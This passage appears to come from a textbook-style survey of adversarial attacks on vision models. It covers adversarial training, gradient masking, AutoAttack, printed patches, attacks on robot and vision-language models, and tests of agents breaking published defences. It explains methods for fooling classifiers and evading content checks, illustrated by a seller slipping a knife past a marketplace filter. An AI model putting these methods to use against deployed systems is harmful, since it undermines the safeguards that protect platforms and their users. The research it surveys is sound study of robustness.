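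Carlini and Wagner's attack takes much more computation than PGD. In their comparison of the seven functions, they used twenty values of c with 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 steps per attack. About 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the optimum, but even that is far more than the twenty steps in Mądry and colleagues' strongest CIFAR-10 test. The extra computation may not matter to a seller who needs one good photograph, but it usually matters to a researcher who has to attack 10,000 test pictures. PGD is also suited to the more common question of whether any adversarial example exists within a given perturbation budget.

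### Adversarial training

The main defence is to include the attack in training. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these worst-case photographs. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of photographs against the current weights, then adjusts the weights using the altered photographs with their correct labels. With seven PGD steps, each batch needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

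The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM both to train their network and to measure the improvement. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, a network can learn the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD. The network also has to be large enough. When they trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks assigned every picture to the same class. The need for a larger network could be a problem for a model designed to fit on a phone, although the networks in that experiment were much smaller than MobileNet.

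Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described would explain some of the drop, since a network that ignores these faint patterns can't use them to classify unaltered pictures.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 published models. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Both figures are for a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, where the budget was half as large, the average loss was 8.5 points. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because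 nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When only exact matches are counted, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

The marketplace would lose this accuracy every day, whether or not anyone attacked it. A loss of 7.6 points means 760 more wrong labels for every 10,000 photographs, most of them from honest sellers. If only a few sellers ever compute an attack, the marketplace could easily be worse off with the robust model.

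The protection is also specific to the maximum perturbation size used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could use slightly larger perturbations.

### Gradient masking

A defence can make PGD fail by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

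Defensive distillation is the best-known early case. Papernot and colleagues, who invented it, train one network with softened outputs and then train a second network to reproduce them. They reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the second network's very large logits. If the knife classifier's logits are multiplied by a hundred, they become 500, 230 and 120. The score for knife then differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a computer rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are therefore zero, and FGSM leaves the photograph unchanged, even though the boundary between "knife" and "kitchenware" hasn't moved. Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes, after which a standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images.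 Their own attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences whose inventors claimed security against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. All nine came from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and seven relied on masked gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarises how they did so.

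Some defences shatter the gradient with an operation that has no useful slope. Suppose the marketplace rounds every brightness to the nearest multiple of 17 before classifying. Values of 120 and 121 both become 119, so the computed slope is zero. But an attacker who can change each brightness by up to 8 can raise 120 to 128, which rounds to 136. The rounding hides the gradient but increases this change from 8 to 17. To get around the defence, the attacker applies the rounding when computing the score, but treats it as leaving the picture unchanged when computing the gradient.

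Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount, so the gradient differs between runs. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. A third group passes the picture through a network repeatedly, which makes the gradient a product of the slopes of each pass. If each pass halves the gradient, thirty passes reduce it to about a billionth of its original size. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that overcome each kind of masking.

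Competent researchers made the understandable mistake of publishing a high robust accuracy after a standard attack failed for a reason that had little to do with robustness.

Some results should have raised suspicion. One is a black-box attack that does better than an attack using the model's weights, since an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this as strong evidence of masking. Another is accuracy too high to be possible. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although anyone who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

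These checks can expose masking but can't rule it out. Researchers made a checklist of five common symptoms and began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the symptoms don't cover every case, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network.

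### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Even without gradient masking, a PGD result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and in most papers the inventors of a defence choose all three when they test it. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes these choices. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model and dataset, and counts the model as failing on a picture if any attack succeeds.

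Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits. In its simplest form, this ratio is the correct label's lead divided by the gap between the first and third largest logits. For the knife photograph, that is (5.0 − 2.3)/(5.0 − 1.2) = 0.71. Multiplying all the logits by a hundred doesn't change the ratio, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can work where gradients are useless. Croce and Hein note that some of the attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, but that at least one always works well.

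In a large test of published defences, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers in almost every case. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences and also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has since demonstrated with another attack. RobustBench had these entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
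|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
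| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best robust accuracy is therefore 73.71%, up from 44.04% with Mądry and colleagues' method. The network that reached it needed 300 million synthetic pictures for a dataset with only 50,000 real training pictures, and an attacker can still make it mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Results are much worse with more classes, and the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table is 42.66%.

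Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure for their method by less than two points. By contrast, Jacobian adversarial regularisation, which appeared at a leading conference, gives almost no protection.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse changes how a trained network processes its internal values, and it seemed to raise the leading network's score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, then lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original. Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the top result in July 2026. Researchers lowered the neural ODE's score by seven points, partly by using images computed on the network that the defence was built from.

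RobustBench tries to avoid such surprises by excluding defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each picture, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. This makes the ranking more reliable, but a company considering an excluded defence won't find an independent figure for it there.

### How much of the work is automated

Software automates nearly every step of computing an adversarial example for an unprotected model. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an early open-source library that provides FGSM as a single ready-made function. RobustBench distributes a package that downloads robust models and runs AutoAttack on them in a few lines of code. Users of either need the model in a form the library can read, but they don't have to derive or even understand a gradient. AutoAttack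 remains a common choice for research. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack partly because it automatically checks whether each attack has run for long enough.

Croce and Hein picked their four attacks by hand, but *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents a program that builds such ensembles automatically.

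An attacker who has to alter many pictures can also train a second network, called a generator, to produce the changes. The generator takes a photograph and outputs δ, and training adjusts its weights to raise the classifier's loss while keeping δ within the budget. Training uses the classifier's gradient, so the attacker needs the classifier's weights or a surrogate model. Afterwards, each new photograph takes one pass through the generator and no gradient computations. Twenty-step PGD on a million photographs takes twenty million gradient computations, so a generator can save considerable computation. However, the generator applies what it learned from other pictures, while PGD searches for a δ suited to each one, and the generator may need retraining when the marketplace updates its classifier.

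Defended models are harder to attack, because someone has to read the defence's code and work out why the standard attack fails. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could be done by language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model writes and runs code over many turns. They started from 612,495 research papers, narrowed them down to 211 that described distinct defences with public code, and got the code from 46 of those running, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidier implementations of published defences from a Google course on evaluating robustness, written to be easy to analyse.

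The agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy by more than half. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the same order as a human expert. It runs the model, makes it differentiable so that it has a gradient, tries FGSM, and then extends that to PGD.

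With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this agent broke 11 of the 51 research implementations (21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke more of the exercises, 18 of 24 (75%), but fewer of the research implementations. The paper gives that lower number as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another. Both figures are far below 75%, so a high score on the exercises is poor evidence that an agent can attack real code.

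Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Most of its failures came before it had attacked anything, and many had more to do with awkward software than with the defences' robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. When a defence masked its gradients, so that PGD ran but failed, the agent never found the fix.

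The 21% may overstate the agents' ability because some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, though giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't noticeably help. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so breaking an implementation doesn't prove that the defence itself is worthless. But the attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is better read as a minimum for what current agents can do than as an estimate of it. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents given a library of earlier methods devised new algorithms for attacking language models and outperformed the published ones.

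## Universal perturbations and printed patches

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute a separate change for each photograph, so a seller with 500 listings has to run either attack 500 times. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes a model's prediction on most inputs. The seller computes it once and adds it to every photograph. He can also give it to other sellers, who can use it without having the model's weights or knowing how it works.

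### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions. If k(x) is the label that the model gives to picture x, then

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, as for any adversarial example
- k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) for at least a chosen share of all pictures, such as 80%

The fooling rate is the share of pictures for which the model's label changes. It compares the model's new label with its earlier one, so it also counts pictures that the model had already mislabelled.

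The linear model with 10,000 pixels has universal perturbations because its slopes are its weights, which are the same for every picture. The same δ therefore takes 3.14 off every score and flips every "knife" picture that scored less than that. In a deep network the slopes differ from picture to picture, so one δ is not guaranteed to work on many of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' program starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current δ already changes the model's answer for a picture, the program moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that takes the picture across a label boundary, adds it to δ and projects the result back into the budget. A change made for one picture can undo δ's effect on another, so the program goes through the set several times and stops when δ changes the model's answer on the chosen share of pictures.

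They used 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten per class, and a budget of 10 brightness steps out of 255. They then tested each δ on 50,000 other pictures, both on the network they had computed it on and on five others:

| Network used to compute δ | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
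| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

A δ transfers better between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in their number of layers, and a δ computed for either one fools the other on about 73% of pictures. The attack also needs little data. With only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, the program found a δ that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures.

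The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker doesn't choose the wrong label, but that is enough for the knife seller. Most of the altered pictures end up with one of a few dominant labels. Training on known universal perturbations gives only limited protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on pictures altered with ten of them, then computed a new one for the retrained network. The new perturbation fooled the network on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7% before the retraining.

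### Patches and expectation over transformation

Someone who wants to fool a camera controls only an object in front of it, whereas a seller who uploads a file controls every pixel that the classifier receives. The camera may not register a change of a few brightness steps, the printer may get the colours wrong, and the object looks different from each angle and distance.

An adversarial patch, like the bright sticker on the knife's blade, deals with the first problem by being conspicuous. Written as a formula, the altered picture is

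x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here p is the patch, M is a mask that is 1 where the patch is and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A patch covering 5% of the marketplace's photograph is a square of about 50 by 50 pixels, each of which can take any value from 0 to 255.

To make a pattern survive printing and viewing, the attacker uses expectation over transformation, the averaging technique that also defeats randomised defences. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, maximise

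E over t ∼ T of [ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

T is a collection of random transformations, such as rotations and changes of scale or lighting, and t is one of them. P(yₜ | t(x′)) is the model's score for the attacker's target label after t is applied to the altered object. The second term penalises visible differences from the original, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between two patterns that will be seen from the front, left and right. Pattern A gives the target label a score of 0.99 from the front but 0.05 from either side, and pattern B gives it 0.60 from all three views. An attacker who optimised for the front view alone would choose A. Expectation over transformation instead maximises the average logarithm of the score across the views, which is −2.00 for A and −0.51 for B, so an attacker using it would choose B. The logarithm heavily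 penalises very low scores, which discourages patterns that fail badly from some angles.

At each step, the program draws a new batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and moves the pattern in the average direction. Athalye and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. For 1,000 flat images, the network gave the target label in 96.4% of simulated views. For 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a target, the average was 83.4%, though some combinations did much worse.

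Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59. It classified the turtle correctly in 2 photographs and the baseball in 10. These results prove that such objects can be made, but two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works. They also found that covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, and so more noticeable, change to the object.

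Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined the three ideas. They averaged over photographs and positions as well as transformations:

p̂ = argmax over p of E over x, t, l of [ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies the transformation t to the patch p and pastes the result onto the photograph x at location l, and ŷ is the target label. Averaging over many photographs makes the patch work against almost any background, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance.

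*Adversarial Patch* describes image patches designed to make classifiers label a picture "toaster". The researchers computed one patch using five ImageNet networks together, and others using four networks, which they then tested on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places on 400 test pictures. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the computed patches. In a physical test, a network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed patch beside the banana, the network's output changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

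Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to the classifier having to give one label to a photograph that may show several things. The classifier learns to pick out whatever stands out most, and the patch is made to stand out more than any real object. They expected a model that labels each object separately to report a toaster and still find the banana. The printed patch also worked on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

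A marketplace seller could digitally paste a patch into the corner of every listing photo as a shop logo, without printing it. The patch could make the image classifier miss a knife that buyers can still see.

### Altered stop signs

The best-known physical attack uses black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. They averaged the loss over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also added a printability score, which multiplies together each pattern colour's distances from all the colours that the printer can produce. The product is zero for a printable colour, so minimising the score favours printable colours.

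They tested the stickers in 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet, and then from a car approaching the sign at up to 20 miles per hour. An attack counted only if the classifier gave the target label, a speed limit:

| Classifier and attack | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| US signs, full-size poster | 100% | 100% |
| US signs, abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
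| US signs, graffiti stickers | 66.7% | not reported |
| German signs, abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the US classifier gave the speed limit a score of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had their weights, and they cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. With random crops that kept most of the sign, the targeted success rate for abstract stickers fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the German one.

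A car has to find the sign before it can classify it, so it uses a detector, a model that locates objects in the whole scene. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), qualified its claim with the word "currently". Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector called YOLO.

### Patches against robot control models

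Vision-language-action models control robots by turning a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot" into arm movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, say that earlier patches against such models work much less well on unfamiliar architectures or fine-tuned versions. They therefore compute a patch that changes a surrogate model's internal representation of the image as much as possible. They found that a linear map from the surrogate's visual features explained about 65% of the variation in another model's features, which suggests why disturbing one model would also disturb the other. They report that the patch transferred consistently across models and in physical tests. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the robot fails at its task in any way.

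Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, attempt the harder, targeted version. They attack models that write out an intermediate plan before acting, such as a box around the object to pick up or a list of subtasks. They first tested how much the plan matters by giving one such model, GraspVLA, a plan for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the planned task in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed one. They optimise their patch to make the model write the attacker's plan and produce the corresponding movements.

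They computed each patch using 25 arrangements of objects and tested it in simulation on these and ten new ones. A trial counted only if the robot completed the attacker's task:

| Attack | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97% | 3.39% | 0.32% | 1.56% |
| Movements only | 9.68% | 6.77% | 0.00% | 5.48% |
| Plan only | 49.52% | 4.03% | 69.04% | 40.86% |
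| Plan and movements | 48.06% | 33.71% | 75.84% | 52.54% |

The average on the ten new arrangements was 51.60%, so the patches' effect was not limited to particular layouts. They were much less effective on other versions of the same model. A patch computed on one MolmoAct checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) succeeded 48.05% of the time on that checkpoint and 18.39% on a related one. For InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33.10% to 9.20% on a version that also receives the robot's current position. The 9.20% rate is not far above the 3.39% for random noise.

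Huang, Zhu and colleagues present this as a warning to companies that fine-tune public models privately, but they ran the MolmoAct test in the opposite direction, from a fine-tuned checkpoint to the pretrained one. The 18.39% result shows that related checkpoints share some weaknesses. An attacker who starts from the public model might do better or worse.

They also printed patches for a real robot running GraspVLA. They asked the robot to pick up a carrot, while the patch directed it to a knife. The patch took over at least one planning step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. In a second test, with objects standing on the patch, two versions succeeded in 19 and 17 of 50 trials. These attacks used the model's weights and measurements of the camera's angle and colours, which an outsider would struggle to get.

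Comparing a robot's plan with its instruction is a promising defence. For GraspVLA, an automatic check rejected 92.5% of attacks in about a fifth of a second. It also rejected 13% of legitimate plans, so a robot that stopped at every rejection would often stop unnecessarily.

### Simpler attacks and tests on commercial products

The main objection to this work is that real attackers have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars already have to cope with missing signs. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. People who stream pirated boxing matches, for example, avoid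 detection by cropping the video or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind.

This argument is persuasive against invisible perturbations, and for stop signs it also weakens the case for patches. The knife seller might well get his listing approved by photographing the knife in its box. A patch is more useful to someone who wants a particular wrong answer, such as one that makes a robot fetch a knife, because covering an object with a bag only hides it. A patch may also stay in place longer if people mistake it for graffiti or a logo. The evidence that patches work on products people can buy is mixed.

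*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented in 2025) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide signs, including Eykholt and colleagues', and computed each one using two public detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour and noted whether the car displayed it.

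In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it succeeded in all three trials. One of these used Eykholt and colleagues' attack, which had transferred less than 20% of the time between research models. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Poor replication is unlikely to explain the gap, because the recreated attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on research models.

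Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If it has a 95% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it has only a 36% chance of hiding the sign throughout. The same memory makes it easier to attack with a fake sign, since a 5% chance of detection at each of those moments gives a 64% chance of detection at least once. Successive video frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

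Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the attacks fooled remembered signs, and the only car without this memory resisted all six attacks on it. The test measured what the dashboard displayed, so it didn't show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to fool camera drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person and moves to keep the box the same size. The pattern makes the box shrink to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were moving away.

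The tests covered three commercial drones, with ten flights each and no access to the drones' software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights, but never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo crashed in 60% of flights and the HoverAir in 80%. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these drones. It contains a human-like shape, so part of its effect may come from its resemblance to a small person rather than from the optimisation. The two drones that crashed follow people at about 2 metres by default, close enough for someone to hit them with a long stick.

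Two other recent tests used research systems rather than cars that people can buy. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch on a sheet of A4 paper while a phone filmed from a car moving at about 7 kilometres per hour. The detector found the person with over 0.9 confidence when the paper was blank, but not when it carried the patch. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches on a phone screen steered a physical test vehicle left, straight and right on command in both test environments. Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that such success would carry over to commercial cars.

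## Attacking a model whose weights are hidden

A knife seller who doesn't have the classifier's weights can use other models to compute an alteration to his photograph and hope that it also fools the marketplace's classifier. Alternatively, he can send the marketplace many photographs and use its responses to work out which changes help.

### Computing the attack on surrogate models

A transfer attack has four steps:

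1. The attacker downloads surrogate models that resemble the hidden one. For a chat model that accepts images, he usually picks several versions of CLIP, because many such models process images with CLIP or a similar encoder.
2. He runs PGD against all the surrogates at once, looking for a change that works on every one of them.
3. Before each gradient computation, he varies the picture at random, for example by cropping it or changing its brightness. A change that survives this is less likely to depend on the quirks of one surrogate.
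4. He sends the finished picture to the hidden model.

An encoder outputs an embedding rather than a label such as "knife", so the attacker picks a target picture and tries to give his own picture a similar embedding. Zhang and colleagues maximise

Σ Sim( f(x), f(t) ), summed over every encoder f in E, subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, x the altered one, t the target and E the set of surrogate encoders. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP embeds pictures and captions in the same space, so t can also be a phrase.

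Suppose the attacker has three encoders and is comparing two alterations. Alteration A reaches a similarity of 0.9 on the first encoder but only 0.1 and 0.2 on the others, a total of 1.2. Alteration B reaches 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, a total of 1.7, so the program selects B. A would be the better choice if the hidden model used the first encoder, but B is safer if the attacker doesn't know which encoder it uses.

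### Early tests on commercial services

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who has no similar model and no large training set. Such an attacker can train a substitute model on the hidden model's labels. He starts with a few pictures, gets the hidden model's labels for them and trains the substitute on the results. He then makes a new picture from each old one by moving it in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, because that is where he most needs the hidden model's label. He gets labels for the new pictures, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. Each round doubles the number of pictures.

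The researchers tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. They uploaded MNIST digits and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose weights and architecture they couldn't see. They began the attack with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and had 6,400 labelled pictures after six rounds. The substitute trained on these pictures classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, but FGSM examples computed on it made MetaMind's classifier mislabel 78.72% of digits at ε = 0.3. When they started from 150 real MNIST digits instead, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24%. With simple linear substitutes, they made a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.19% of adversarial examples and one hosted by Google mislabel 88.94%.

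Papernot and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture matters little, but the nine architectures they compared gave rates from 43.48% to 75.74% at ε = 0.4. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier and found that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every kind it studied except decision trees.

These tests used small images and a large budget. Training a substitute for a large modern model is much harder, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* estimates that only a handful of companies could train one for GPT-3. An attacker who can download a good encoder doesn't need to train a substitute.

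Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used downloaded models. They took 100 ImageNet pictures and five public networks, computed attacks on one network or on four together, and tested them on a network they had left out:

| Goal | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 61% to 95% | 94% to 100% |
| A chosen wrong label | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |

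The typical change per pixel was about 23 brightness steps with one surrogate and about 30 in the targeted attacks with four surrogates, far more than the 8 steps a budget of 8/255 allows.

Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier. Of the pictures computed on four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to the true content and 18% got labels close to the target. For pictures computed on one network, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai's labels didn't match ImageNet's, so the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close enough.

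### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the linear approximation behind FGSM. Let g be the hidden model's gradient and θ the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, which raises the hidden model's loss by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

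Transfer depends on how steep the hidden model's loss is and how closely the two gradients align. An attacker who has the hidden model's weights can align them exactly, making θ zero and gaining the full ε‖g‖.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier had weights (2, −1) and a gradient of (−0.54, 0.27), with length 0.60. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who has the weights can raise the loss by about 0.060. A surrogate with weights (1, −1) has a gradient in the direction (−1, 1). Its cosine with the hidden model's gradient is 0.95, so an attack computed on the surrogate still raises the hidden model's loss by 0.057. A surrogate with weights (1, 2) has a gradient at right angles to the hidden model's, so to a first approximation the attack doesn't change the loss.

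The surrogate's stability also matters. If its loss has bumps that would disappear after training on a different sample of pictures, the attack may climb a bump that the hidden model doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, whose loss varies less between training samples, tended to make better surrogates. They also advise attackers to use the whole perturbation budget rather than stop as soon as the surrogate gives a wrong answer. The hidden model's boundary between labels is unlikely to be in exactly the same place as the surrogate's, so a picture that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the hidden model's.

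Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, mostly with small models. Results from larger networks seem to conflict with the theory. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, yet untargeted attacks transferred well. Part of the explanation may be that gradients almost at right angles can still agree enough to help an attack transfer. For an image of 150,528 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05 is close to zero but about twenty times what chance would produce.

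Liu and colleagues offer another partial explanation. They mapped the region around one example picture in which each network gave the correct label. The edges of these regions lay in similar places for all five networks, but farther out the networks gave different wrong labels. This fits the gap between the two kinds of attack, since a picture pushed out of one network's correct region will often leave the others' too, without getting the same wrong label from each network.

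The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described would explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. The gradients should be even more similar when the networks share a pretrained encoder.

### Production models in May 2026

Zhang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested whether this decade-old method works on current vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They deliberately used an existing technique, running standard PGD for 15,000 steps against several public CLIP encoders, usually with ε = 8/255. They had no access to the weights or architecture of the vision-language models they were attacking.

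One test used photographs of eight well-documented historical events, including the first moon landing, altered so that their embeddings matched the phrase "fake news". Each model was asked five times about each event whether it was real, for a total of 40 answers per model. Another test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to match each of the other nine, for a total of 90 pictures. The models were asked who was in each picture.

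| Model | Called the event fake | Named the target person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | excluded | excluded |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | excluded | excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 22.2% | 84.4% |

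The researchers left Claude and GPT out of the identity test because both refuse to identify people in images.

The results for historical events are hard to interpret because the photographs really had been altered, and in a separate check several models could identify the altered version of a picture from its visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore have been responses to the noise rather than to a false impression of the scene. The paper also reports that the attack succeeded in most cases against every model except Claude Opus 4.6, but it succeeded against Qwen in only 19 of 40 cases (47.5%).

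The identity test is stronger evidence, because noise alone wouldn't make a model name one particular wrong person. The rates in the last column are less informative, since they also count answers that name nobody.

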